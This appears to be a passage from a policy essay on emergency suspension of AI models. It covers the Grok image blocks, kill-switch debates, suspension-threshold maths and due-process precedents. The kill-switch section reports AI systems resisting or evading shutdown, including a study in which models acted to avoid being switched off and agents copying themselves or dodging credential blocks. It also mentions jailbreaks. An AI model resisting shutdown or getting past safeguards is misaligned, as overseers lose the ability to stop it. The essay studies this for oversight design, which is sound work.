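Substitutes matter much less when the danger comes from what the model does by itself. If a faulty agent is deleting customers' files, those customers won't look for another agent that does the same. Suspending it prevents the harm even if equally capable agents stay on sale, provided they don't share the fault. An official should therefore ask whether anyone wants the harmful behaviour before giving much weight to the argument that other models can do it too.

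*Deployment Corrections* also warns that a company that suspends its model may lose customers to a less careful one, which discourages other companies from acting. The framework recommends that companies share information about threats and incidents. This would also help an official find out whether a fault affects one model or the whole industry.

### Grok's sexualised images, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on his social network, X. In early January 2026 it drew worldwide criticism for altering photos of real people to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Some of the images involved children. xAI first responded by limiting image generation and editing to paying customers. This reduced the number of people who could make such images and probably made those people easier to identify, but paying customers could still make them.

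Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk's chatbot Grok*, report that Indonesia blocked Grok on Saturday, January 10, and Malaysia followed on Sunday. The Philippines blocked it on January 16. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12 without blocking the chatbot first.

#### What each authority relied on

Indonesia cited initial findings that Grok lacked effective safeguards to stop people from making pornography out of real photos of Indonesian residents. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, identifies Grok's "digital undressing" ability as the trigger.

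Malaysia had a better record. Its communications regulator cited repeated misuse and had also sent notices to X and xAI that month demanding stronger safeguards. The companies' replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images, which happens only after someone has made them. The regulator then imposed the block, calling it "preventive and proportionate", and said it would last until effective safeguards were in place.

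The Philippine authorities carried out a joint technical assessment. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) quotes one finding from it, that Grok had "previously been associated with" such images, which had led Indonesia, Malaysia and others to act. Another country's decision is weak evidence because that country may have been wrong. That weakness hardly mattered here, since the images were public and officials could easily have tested Grok themselves.

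The evidence that Grok was causing harm was therefore strong, and the harm was partly irreparable because nobody can retrieve every copy of an image. But the blocks were much broader than the problem, which lay in the image tools. People in the three countries also lost a chatbot that answered ordinary questions. Governments could only block Grok as a whole, because only xAI could switch off a single function. That makes Malaysia's notices important, since they showed that the regulator had asked for a narrower remedy and that the company's answer was inadequate.

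The blocks also couldn't stop someone abroad from altering a Malaysian woman's photo. Determined offenders could switch to modified open-weight image models, which Casper and colleagues report have become the most common means of making synthetic child sexual abuse material. But using Grok took no technical skill, and it worked inside a social network with a ready audience, so restricting it could still prevent a lot of casual abuse.

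#### How the blocks ended

The Philippines restored access after five days. A senior cybercrime official said his agency had checked xAI's new safeguards and was satisfied. Malaysia lifted its block of nearly two weeks soon after meeting company representatives on January 21. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) notes that the Malaysian regulator confirmed there were new safety measures but did not specify them.

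Indonesia restored access to Grok conditionally after three weeks, based on a written commitment from X, and promised to keep verifying the company's measures. According to Social Media Today, it warned that it could block Grok again if it found further violations.

Such a condition is sensible, but a commitment is weaker evidence than a test. Officials could have sent Grok the same requests before and after the repair and published how often it complied. None of the three announcements included such results.

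Later reports suggest that the problem wasn't fully solved. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the platform. A site can keep hosting old images after it stops producing new ones, so this doesn't prove that the new safeguards had failed. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reported that two American state attorneys general sued Musk's businesses on November 23, alleging that the companies had avoided safeguards when designing and launching Grok.

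### Objections to kill switches

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has prompted debate about whether an emergency switch would work. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out that refineries and chemical plants already have emergency shutdown systems, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A chemical plant can measure pressure and temperature, but no instrument measures how dangerous a model is, so people would still have to decide when to use the switch.

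#### There may be nothing central to switch off

Andrellos Mitchell, a lawyer quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful AI Models?*, objects that a switch assumes a central point of control, while people copy and modify weights beyond anyone's reach. He is right about open-weight models, but a hosted model's provider is a central point of control, as Anthropic showed on June 12. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise considers shutdown relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres.

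Cutting the electricity is a poor alternative. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do it fast enough. Officials would first have to find the right building, and backup generators might then keep it running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent grid disconnections. If a company refused to act, the realistic option would be a court order.

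#### The model may resist

*The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that an AI system, unlike an ordinary machine, may be able to understand its own stop mechanism and defeat it. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running, so a sufficiently goal-directed one could resist shutdown even if nobody intended it to. TechRound cites a Berkeley study in which seven leading models acted to avoid shutdown.

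Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the arguments for a catastrophe of this kind need substantial further assumptions and evidence. He adds that some proposed solutions make models perform much worse.

In practice, the off switch should be outside the model, so that it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, told AFP that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing resources (RTL Today, *Debate over potential dangers*, 2026). MuleSoft applies the same principle by blocking credentials, and claims that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Both methods can fail if the agent has already copied itself or obtained credentials that its operator doesn't know about.

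*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) deals with systems that have got that far. If people can still regain control, they should first cut off whatever the system needs to operate freely and spread, and remove the system later. If they can't, a shutdown plan is no use, and society has to rely on its ability to withstand the damage.

#### The switch may be a weakness

An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, compares an AI kill switch to a chip that the NSA developed in 1993. The chip encrypted calls but gave the government a way to decrypt them, and within a year researchers had found a serious flaw in it. The article admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip put private messages at risk, while a kill switch could make a service unavailable. An attacker who triggered the switch could take down every bank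 or power company that relied on the model. The article also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI agents that the US government can turn off.

For hosted models, this objection is weaker than it sounds. Their providers can already switch them off, so the law would add little vulnerability if it left control of the switch with the provider and required more than one person to approve using it. Foreign customers also learned in June 2026 that the US government could cut off their access without a kill switch law. The objection is much stronger for models that customers run on their own machines, because a remote switch would give attackers a new way to reach them.

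#### Rivals abroad may carry on

Britain's government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, quotes the argument that systems built in the United States would still overtake the country. This is a fair objection to halting development in one country, but a weaker one to suspending a particular model that is harming people there, because a faulty agent is worth stopping even when competing products stay on sale.

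A more ambitious proposal came in 2024 from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which suggested AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. Withdrawing the licence could stop even a downloaded model if it was running on one of these chips. But it could also stop everything else on those chips, so an attacker who gained control of the licensing system could do far more damage than one who switched off a single model.

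## Calculating how much evidence is enough

Few of the laws on emergency suspension specify how probable the danger must be. No single figure would suit every case, because the answer depends on what each mistake costs and on how much good the suspension would do. An official can work it out from four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the danger is real.
- *H* is the harm the model would do during the investigation if the danger is real and the model stays in use.
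- *e* is the share of *H* that suspension would prevent.
- *C* is the cost of suspending the model for the same period.

On average, suspension prevents harm worth *p* × *e* × *H*. It is worthwhile when this exceeds *C*, that is, when *p* exceeds the suspension threshold, *C*/(*eH*).

As with an emergency order against a pesticide, *H* includes only the harm expected during the investigation and the later damage from anything irreversible that happens in that time.

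The variable *e* accounts for the capability the model adds, so it is close to zero if attackers could get the same help from another model tomorrow. An official who has already excluded from *H* the harm attackers could do with other tools shouldn't also lower *e* for that reason, since that would count the availability of those tools twice.

*H* and *C* must be in the same unit, usually money, which means putting a value on lives. American regulators value each death avoided at about $10 million or a little more.

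### An invented example

Suppose an investigation will take 20 working days, and suspending the model for that long would cost $200 million. If the danger is real, leaving the model in use would cause $5 billion of harm, and suspension would prevent 80 percent of it, or $4 billion. The threshold is the cost of suspension divided by the harm it would prevent, which is $200 million divided by $4 billion, or 5 percent. On these figures, officials should suspend the model if the probability of danger is above 5 percent, even if the model is probably harmless.

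Now suppose copies of the model are already circulating, so suspension would prevent only 10 percent of the harm. The threshold rises to 40 percent. The potential harm is as great as before, but officials need much stronger evidence because suspension would prevent much less of it.

The option of a narrower measure can also raise the probability needed to justify full suspension. Suppose the provider could block one function for $10 million and prevent 60 percent of the harm. Full suspension would cost another $190 million and prevent another 20 percent of the harm, worth $1 billion. It would then be justified only if the probability of harm were at least 19 percent ($190 million divided by $1 billion).

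| Choice | Extra cost | Extra harm prevented if the danger is real | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one function instead of doing nothing | $10 million | $3 billion | 0.3% |
| Suspend fully instead of doing nothing | $200 million | $4 billion | 5% |
| Suspend fully instead of blocking one function | $190 million | $1 billion | 19% |
| Suspend fully instead of doing nothing, with copies circulating | $200 million | $0.5 billion | 40% |

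An official who compares full suspension only with doing nothing will therefore suspend too readily. At a probability of 10 percent, full suspension is better than doing nothing by $200 million on average, but blocking the function is better by $290 million.

### The formula for injunctions

The best-known formula of this kind comes from a dispute over surgical staplers. A small manufacturer, Hospital Products, had ended its contract with a much larger distributor, and a trial judge ordered it to honour the contract until the trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (Posner, 1986), a federal appeals court upheld the order. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should grant a preliminary injunction only if

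*P* × *H*<sub>p</sub> > (1 − *P*) × *H*<sub>d</sub>

Here *P* is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*<sub>p</sub> is the harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the injunction, and *H*<sub>d</sub> is the harm to the defendant if the court grants it. *Injunctions by the Numbers* (Silberman, 1987) traces the idea to the law professor John Leubsdorf, who proposed in 1978 that courts choose the option with the smaller probable loss of rights.

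Posner's formula differs from the suspension threshold mainly in the term (1 − *P*), which weights the defendant's loss by the probability that the defendant is in the right. A company has no right to profits it makes by breaking the law, and *Preliminary Injunctions on a Blank Slate* (Bray, 2026) likewise leaves out the costs of obeying the law.

That reasoning might justify discounting an AI provider's lost revenue, but not its customers' losses. A hospital that loses access to a model has done nothing wrong, and its loss is just as large if the danger turns out to be real. Posner allowed courts to add harm to third parties to either side of the formula. But if a court adds the hospital's loss to the defendant's side, that loss counts for less as the plaintiff's case gets stronger, whereas an official should count it in full.

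Using the injunction formula in the example would lower the 5 percent threshold only to 4.8 percent, but it would lower the 40 percent threshold to 29 percent. The choice of formula matters most when the losses from suspension are large compared with the harm it can prevent. If those losses exceed the harm, suspension is never justified under the suspension formula, but it is justified under the injunction formula once the plaintiff is likely enough to win.

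Posner's *P* is also a prediction about a lawsuit, whereas an official needs the probability of danger. The two can differ because a provider can break a documentation rule with a harmless model or obey every rule with a dangerous one. Bray comes closer to what an official needs by arguing that, when a court acts to keep its options open, the strength of the legal case matters only because it affects how probable each irreparable harm is.

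### Updating the probability as evidence arrives

The formula gives the probability an official needs, and Bayes' rule shows how close the evidence comes to it. The calculation is easiest with odds, where a probability of 1 percent is 1 to 99. The official updates the odds by multiplying them by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the danger is real than if it isn't.

Suppose an official initially puts the chance of a serious danger at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. A report then arrives that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. The report is fairly strong evidence, but the danger is still probably not real because it was so unlikely at the start. An independent laboratory then reproduces the result, which is five times as likely if the danger is real. The odds become 50 to 99, a probability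 of about 34 percent.

In the example, blocking the function is the best choice after the report, and full suspension is best after the reproduction. If copies are circulating, even 34 percent is not enough for full suspension. The initial 1 percent was above the 0.3 percent threshold for blocking the function, so on these figures the provider should have blocked it before anyone reported a problem.

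The multiplication works only if the second piece of evidence is independent of the first. Besides Amazon, five companies reportedly told officials in June 2026 that they had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If each found its own way, and each report was twice as likely if the danger was real than if it was not, together they would multiply the odds of a real danger by 32. If all five were repeating Amazon's finding, they would add almost nothing to it.

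#### What a test result is worth

The weight of a result depends on how often the same test would give that result for a safe model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with invented success rates. If an attack works on 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, its success multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. If it instead works on 85 percent of safe models, the multiplier is only 1.06. A high success rate therefore proves little unless testers have also tried the attack on models that everyone considers safe.

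Kaur also warns against comparing evidence for two different claims as if the claims were the same. A reproduced harmful answer is strong evidence that the model *can* give it, but much weaker evidence of the danger in the example, $5 billion of damage within 20 days.

A test in which nothing goes wrong can lower the probability that a model is dangerous, but how much depends on how rare the fault is. Suppose a dangerous model would give harmful help once in every 100 prompts and an acceptable one once in every 200. By Kaur's formula, 520 prompts without a harmful answer divide the odds by about 14, lowering a 34 percent probability to under 4 percent. If the dangerous model would fail only once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one once in 2,000, the same clean result lowers 34 percent only to 28 percent. A provider that offers a clean test as grounds for keeping its model in use should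 therefore state how rare a fault the test could have found. Anyone who repeats a test until it gives the answer they want also needs a stricter standard, as drug regulators do when they check the same data every week.

### When to wait for a test

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a similar decision about whether to develop wild land. Preserved land can still be developed later, but development can't be undone. If people may later learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has extra value because they can still act on what they learn. Economists call this quasi-option value.

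The argument usually favours suspending a hosted model, because the provider can restore access later, whereas nobody can recall a released pathogen. It is weaker when suspension does permanent damage, for instance by leaving flaws open to attackers, and it fails when the harm has already escaped the provider's control. Suspension also prevents the provider from observing how customers use the model, so officials may learn more by limiting access to a few known customers than by shutting it down completely.

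The example shows how much a quick test can be worth. Spread evenly over the 20 days, the suspension costs $10 million a day, and a real danger would do $250 million of harm a day. Suppose that the probability of a real danger is 9 percent, that blocking one function isn't possible, and that a one-day test would settle the question. Suspending the model during the test is better than leaving it on by about $8 million on average. Running the test, and lifting the suspension the next day if the danger isn't real, saves about $173 million on average compared with suspending the model for all 20 days. Starting the test promptly therefore matters much more here than deciding whether to suspend the model while it runs.

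Whether to suspend the model during the day of the test matters far more if the harm could come all at once. If officials have good reason to expect an attack that night, most of *H* falls on the first day, and they should suspend the model while they test it.

Waiting for a test is pointless if no likely result would change the decision. If the probability is 34 percent and the threshold for suspension is 19 percent, a clean test that could lower the probability only to 28 percent would not change the decision. An official should look for a more informative test or act without one.

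Bray thinks judges should design provisional orders to allow for learning. A court can limit an order to a day, a week or a month and revise it as the facts come in. He also advises judges against trying to prevent every harm in the meantime. An official could follow the same advice by naming the test to be run during a suspension and suspending the model only for as long as the test requires.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

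The formula works poorly when the possible harm is enormous, because the decision then depends on differences between tiny probabilities that nobody has evidence to distinguish. Suppose someone claims that a model could cause human extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion. If suspension costs $200 million and would prevent 80 percent of that harm, the threshold is about 1 in 320 million. The formula then requires suspension at a probability of 1 in 100 million and forbids it at 1 in 100 billion.

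Almost any model would fail such a test, because nobody can prove that the chance is lower. The result would also depend on who had imagined the worse disaster, since the provider could use the same argument against suspension. It could claim that there is a 1 in 100 million chance that its model will find the one flaw that would otherwise lead to extinction.

One remedy is to require a minimum level of plausibility before doing the calculation. Posner came to accept a similar requirement. According to Silberman, he wrote in a 1987 case that a court should not grant an injunction to a party with "no chance or only a very slight chance" of winning, however strongly the balance of harms favors that party. The EU's precaution rule similarly excludes purely hypothetical risks.

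The minimum should be set by the kind of evidence, with at least one test result or incident involving this model that would have been less likely if the model were safe. An official can then take a small probability of harm seriously if somebody has a reason for the figure. A fixed numerical minimum would be a mistake because, like the courts' requirement that harm be "likely", it would exclude a rare but terrible danger even when the evidence for it was good.

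Another remedy is to let officials act on weak evidence, but only for a short time. In the example, a three-day suspension would cost about $30 million instead of $200 million. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but the same tiny probability would also justify renewing the suspension again and again, so a time limit works only if renewal requires new evidence.

Some people would accept the result and act on the tiny probability. Their case is better than it may sound, because a 1 in 1 million chance of losing eight billion lives amounts to an expected 8,000 deaths, and governments spend a great deal to prevent that many. But the same argument applies equally to every advanced model, so it supports licensing all of them or stopping development, not suspending this model today while its rivals keep running. For emergency suspensions, the best rule is probably to require a minimum of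 evidence about the particular model and set a short time limit.

### The dispute over demanding strong evidence

AI researchers have argued about a broader version of this question since 2024, when California was considering a bill on the safety of advanced models. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote that "highly committal policy" should require evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard". They argued that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They wanted more research on how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing technologies, better early warning, and a plan that matches possible events to policy responses.

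Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and there is no record of disasters that haven't happened yet. Companies also choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that the 2024 proposal didn't list the ties that five of its seventeen signatories had to AI or technology companies. Those ties are a good reason to examine the proposal carefully, but they don't refute it.

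The two sides disagree less about emergency suspensions than they appear to. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules. A suspension is plainly substantive, while an order to hand over logs or run a comparison is process.

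The remaining disagreement is mostly about how drastic a suspension is. The high standard that Bommasani and colleagues want would make no sense for a three-day block on one function, but it may be right for a month-long shutdown of a model that hospitals use, unless the possible harm from leaving it running is also very large.

Casper and colleagues' point about disclosure also affects how officials should update their estimate of the danger. If a provider would have withheld bad results, its silence is about equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so officials should barely lower their estimate. They should lower it much more if the provider must report such results and usually does.

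Governments can also make the dilemma less severe by preparing, because an agency that can test a model in a day will have to act on weak evidence only for that day. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, interviewed in *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026), argue that governments should build the expertise to regulate well when they need to, instead of trusting the market or setting detailed rules too early.

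### The objection that the numbers are invented

Posner's formula drew harsh criticism. Judge Swygert, who dissented in the stapler case, complained that the majority never gave any of its own symbols a value, and predicted that lawyers would "dust off their calculators". The 1987 article *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* called the attempt "an abomination in theory and practice". Silberman thought the formula gave a false impression of precision, and noted that no appeals court had put numbers into it since. Posner had anticipated some of this criticism, saying that he wanted to help judges see how the factors relate to each other, not to force them into a "quantitative straitjacket".

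The objection is stronger for AI than for staplers, because a judge can draw on experience of similar contracts, but there is no long record of AI alarms to show how many were real. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because there is no past data to calibrate the estimates. The starting probability in the example was invented, and it has a large effect on the result. With the same two pieces of evidence, starting at 0.1 percent gives a final probability of about 5 percent, and starting at 5 percent gives about 72 percent.

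The harm is just as uncertain. Lichtman (2002), in *Uncertainty and the Standard for Preliminary Relief*, argues that courts usually know as little about the harms as about who will win, so they can't make up for a doubtful prediction with an equally doubtful estimate of harm. If the example's $5 billion estimate could be off by a factor of five in either direction, the threshold for choosing full suspension over doing nothing could be anywhere from 1 to 25 percent. The errors may also be correlated, since a person who exaggerates the probability of a danger is likely to exaggerate its size.

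The uncertainty remains even when officials leave out the numbers. An official who suspends a model "out of caution" has still assumed something about how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and what would be lost by suspending the model, and nobody else can check those assumptions. Writing the assumptions down shows where people disagree. Two officials may both put the danger at 10 percent and still reach opposite conclusions because one thinks attackers will switch to another model. They can then test the other model instead of arguing about how cautious to be.

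Officials should therefore use ranges of estimates and not treat the result as decisive. If suspension is worthwhile even with the lowest reasonable estimate of the danger and the highest of the harm from suspending, they don't need better numbers. If it isn't worthwhile even with the highest estimate of the danger and the lowest of that harm, they should leave the model in use. When the answer changes within the range, as it does in the example, a restriction that causes little disruption and a fast test are usually better than either suspending the model or leaving it unrestricted.

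## Acting before a hearing, then reviewing and lifting the suspension

Officials often conclude that a suspension is worthwhile after hearing from only one side. American courts allow officials to act first and hear the other side later if they have reliable grounds and the hearing comes soon. The Supreme Court developed these conditions in cases involving a disability pension, a racehorse and a small bank in Iowa.

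### When officials may act first

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled, sent him its reasons and invited a reply. He disputed one point and wrote that the agency already had enough evidence. His payments stopped. He could have had a full hearing afterwards, but he sued for one beforehand. Justice Powell, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), rejected the claim on behalf of the Court and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure officials owe someone:

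1. How important is the private interest that the official action affects?
2. How likely is a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much would an extra safeguard help?
3. What is the government's interest, including the expense of the extra safeguard?

Eldridge lost partly because the decision relied on medical reports, which a hearing would have done little to improve. He could also have collected the missed payments if he later won. An AI provider usually can't recover its losses from the US government, so it has a better claim to be heard early.

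The second factor is especially useful for AI because it involves comparing safeguards. A formal hearing before the June 2026 order would have taken days. Running Amazon's tests on a rival model might have taken an afternoon, and officials would probably have learned more from those tests than from a hearing.

The law professor Jerry Mashaw objected in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the three factors concentrate on technique and neglect the values that due process is meant to serve. People have an interest in knowing why the government has taken something from them, even if the explanation changes nothing, and a purely practical view that values a hearing only for the mistakes it prevents leaves this interest out. The interest is weaker for a large company than for a disabled man, but the company's customers have it too.

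Due process protects only certain interests, such as property. A provider's business would probably qualify, but a customer who has lost access to a chatbot would have more difficulty showing a protected interest. A due process claim matters for export orders because Congress has exempted them from most ordinary judicial review, and constitutional claims are among the few still available.

### How much evidence, and how soon a hearing

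In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that New York officials could suspend a horse trainer before a hearing if they had probable cause. They had suspended John Barchi for 15 days after a urine test found a drug in a horse he trained, following a race in June 1976. State rules presumed that the trainer had either drugged the horse or failed to guard it. Two lie-detector tests supported Barchi's claim that he knew nothing about the drug, but the Court found the testing official's word sufficient for an immediate suspension, "although untested and not beyond error".

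Barchi still won because New York law set no deadline for a hearing and gave the racing board another 30 days to decide after it. He could easily have served the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. The Court held that he was entitled to a hearing that would start and finish "without appreciable delay".

The NSA's reported opinion that someone could remove Fable's guardrails was similar to the testing official's statement about Barchi's horse. But that official was reporting the result of a prescribed test, and nobody has said what the NSA tested. Barchi also had 16 days to give investigators his side before the suspension began, while Anthropic had some phone calls on the day of the order.

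In the third case, a grand jury indicted the president of the Farmers State Bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the agency suspended him without a hearing. Once he requested a hearing, the law gave the FDIC up to 30 days to hold it and another 60 to decide. The US Supreme Court unanimously upheld this timetable in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). Officials may postpone a hearing in an urgent case if they are protecting an important public interest and have "substantial assurance" that their action isn't baseless. Whether the delay is too long depends on the harm it does to the suspended person, the government's reasons for it, and how likely the first decision is to be wrong.

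The grand jury's finding helped justify the 90 days because it came from a body independent of the FDIC, which made a baseless suspension unlikely. An outside laboratory that reproduced a dangerous result could provide similar assurance about an AI model. A regulator that has only its own first impression should have to hold the hearing much sooner.

The Court also thought that the suspension would add little to the damage the indictment had already done to the banker's reputation. An AI provider's reputation may be undamaged before a suspension, since many customers will first learn of the problem from the suspension itself. But the Court also held that officials need not hear live witnesses in every case, and this suits AI well, because a hearing about a model could consist of written arguments and a supervised rerun of the disputed test.

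A hearing becomes more urgent when the original evidence weakens. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the US Supreme Court allowed a state university to suspend a campus police officer without pay, and without a prior hearing, after his arrest on drug charges. But it observed that the risk of a mistake rose substantially once the charges were dropped, and sent the case back for a lower court to consider whether the university had heard him promptly enough. Likewise, if a second laboratory fails to reproduce the jailbreak that prompted a suspension, officials should hold the hearing sooner.

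Delay is costly both before and after a suspension order. In the example used earlier to calculate the suspension threshold, suspending the model costs $10 million a day and, if the danger is real, prevents $200 million of harm a day. At a 34 percent probability of danger, waiting six hours to hear the provider would allow $17 million of harm on average, while suspending the model for those six hours would cost $2.5 million, so officials should suspend first. There is still a 66 percent chance that the alarm is false. Assuming a hearing would reveal this, holding it on the tenth day of the suspension instead of the second would waste $80 million if the alarm is false, or about $53 million on average.

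### The deadlines compared

| Law | Reasons given to the company | Hearing beforehand | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | The grounds for finding a probable danger | A chance to consult the FDA | Hearing within 10 days |
| EU product law | The "exact grounds" | At least 10 working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent | Hearing "as soon as possible", then a prompt review |
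| Proposed AI Kill Switch Act | None required | None required | Company may petition within 48 hours; decision within five days |

The 10 days for a device hearing are working days under the FDA's procedural rules, *Medical Device Recall Authority*, so they can amount to two weeks. The FDA then has 15 working days after the hearing to announce its decision. If the grounds prove inadequate, the U.S. Code requires the agency to cancel the order.

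Other American laws set different deadlines. The US Code requires a hearing within two days of an order to stop distributing a dangerous food, which makes sense for goods that spoil. Cosmetics companies get a hearing within 10 days on "whether adequate evidence exists to justify the order", according to the text on FindLaw. The proposed FRONTIER Act also uses the phrase "adequate evidence", but a court would find little guidance in the cosmetics provision because it dates only from 2022.

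Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), authorities must also tell the company what legal remedies it has and the time limits for using them. Article 94 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*, extends these rights, with any necessary changes, to providers of general-purpose models.

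Those rights matter most if the European Commission uses its new power to order interim measures. The Commission's procedural regulation gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before a fine, but sets no deadline for a hearing on an interim measure and no expiry date for the measure. A provider would have to rely on the general right to a hearing "as soon as possible", and could reasonably argue that this means within days.

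The AI Kill Switch Act sets the shortest deadlines, but they give the company little protection. Under this US House bill, the company may ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails automatically. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

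An automatic refusal at least lets the company go to court without waiting for an answer. But the court might then have to review an order that nobody has explained to the company. The Secretary must explain the determination to Congress, and the bill could easily require the Secretary to send the company a copy of that explanation. It would also be better for the order to lapse when the Secretary misses the deadline than for the petition to be refused.

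### The June 2026 letter

Loveless calls the government's case for the Anthropic order persuasive on one reading, in which officials stop a possible export first and settle the technical merits later. That is a good argument for acting before a hearing, but it depends on someone settling the merits afterward. As far as is known, the letter did not provide for that.

The letter gave no reasons, and Anthropic said that by that evening the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Anthropic had a report that it believed was the basis of the order, so it could prepare an answer, but it had to guess the government's grounds. A device manufacturer would have received a statement of the grounds, and an EU authority would have had to provide one even in an emergency.

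The letter allowed Anthropic to seek relief by applying for a licence, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that it explained what Anthropic had to prove to get one. The two sides met at the Commerce Department on the Monday after the order, well before a device hearing would have been due. But the meeting was a negotiation with the department that had issued the order, and nobody independent presided. The suspension ended without the government having to prove its case, as Barchi's might have.

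The risk of favouritism was serious because of the government's earlier disputes with Anthropic. Rozenshtein notes that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to stop working with the company. His remarks don't show why Commerce acted, and officials maintained that Mythos was more capable than its rivals. A written comparison with those rivals would have let others judge that claim.

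A published standard would help too. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controlling a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do from controlling it simply because it has a sensitive ability. The second approach covers far more models. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for it, because proof that an ability is new may come too late. But an official who uses it against one company should explain why rival models with the same ability remain on sale. The government's testing centre, CAISI, already evaluates models before release, but Hoefer objects that no published rule connects its findings to restrictions.

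### When evidence should stay secret

Publishing all the evidence can make the danger worse. A jailbreak a few sentences long would spread within hours, and people could try it on other companies' models. A test result may reveal an unpatched flaw in hospital software, and an intelligence report may expose its source.

These reasons justify keeping evidence from the public, but they mostly don't justify keeping it from the provider. The provider needs to reproduce a weakness to repair it, and it normally also wants to keep the technique quiet. Anthropic already had Amazon's report in June, so hiding the jailbreak from the company would have protected nothing. However, sharing the details behind the suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos might have revealed how officials got their information.

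The European Commission's AI rules contain a useful model for such cases. Before the Commission imposes a fine, a limited number of named outside lawyers and technical experts may read the unredacted file if they promise not to share it, even with the company that hired them. The Commission may require them to read it on its own premises. In exceptional circumstances, it can withhold a document entirely if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the document's value to the defence. This access begins only after preliminary findings, which may be too late for an emergency suspension. However, officials could use the same arrangement within a day or two of ordering one.

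The company still needs enough information to answer the allegations. In a 2009 case on terrorism suspects, the House of Lords held that a person under a control order must know enough about the allegations to instruct the lawyers who see the secret evidence. A company has less at stake than someone confined to a flat, but an expert who reads in the secret evidence that "a telecommunications customer passed access to a foreign laboratory" may similarly need the company's staff to check the customer's logs.

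Officials can usually give the public a summary as well, covering the kind of harm, how often the attack worked, who reproduced it and how rival models performed, without publishing the prompt itself. They should publish more after the repair, when keeping the details secret does less to prevent harm.

### Deciding whether to continue

Officials should keep the burden of proof when they want to extend a suspension. Otherwise they could suspend a model on a suspicion and wait for the provider to prove it safe, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model. The banking law in *Mallen* put the burden on the suspended person, who had to show that he posed no threat to depositors or public confidence. Shifting the burden this way is easier to defend after an independent grand jury has found probable cause than after one reported jailbreak.

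The provider should still have to produce its logs and test results. If it refuses, officials can reasonably extend the suspension for as long as the refusal prevents them from investigating. Once officials have proved a serious danger at a hearing, the provider should have to prove that it has repaired the model, since it knows what it changed.

#### Does the evidence have to get stronger?

A longer suspension doesn't always need stronger evidence. If another week of suspension causes as much harm as the first and prevents as much, the threshold for evidence stays the same. But the estimate of the danger should change, because officials have had time to look for it.

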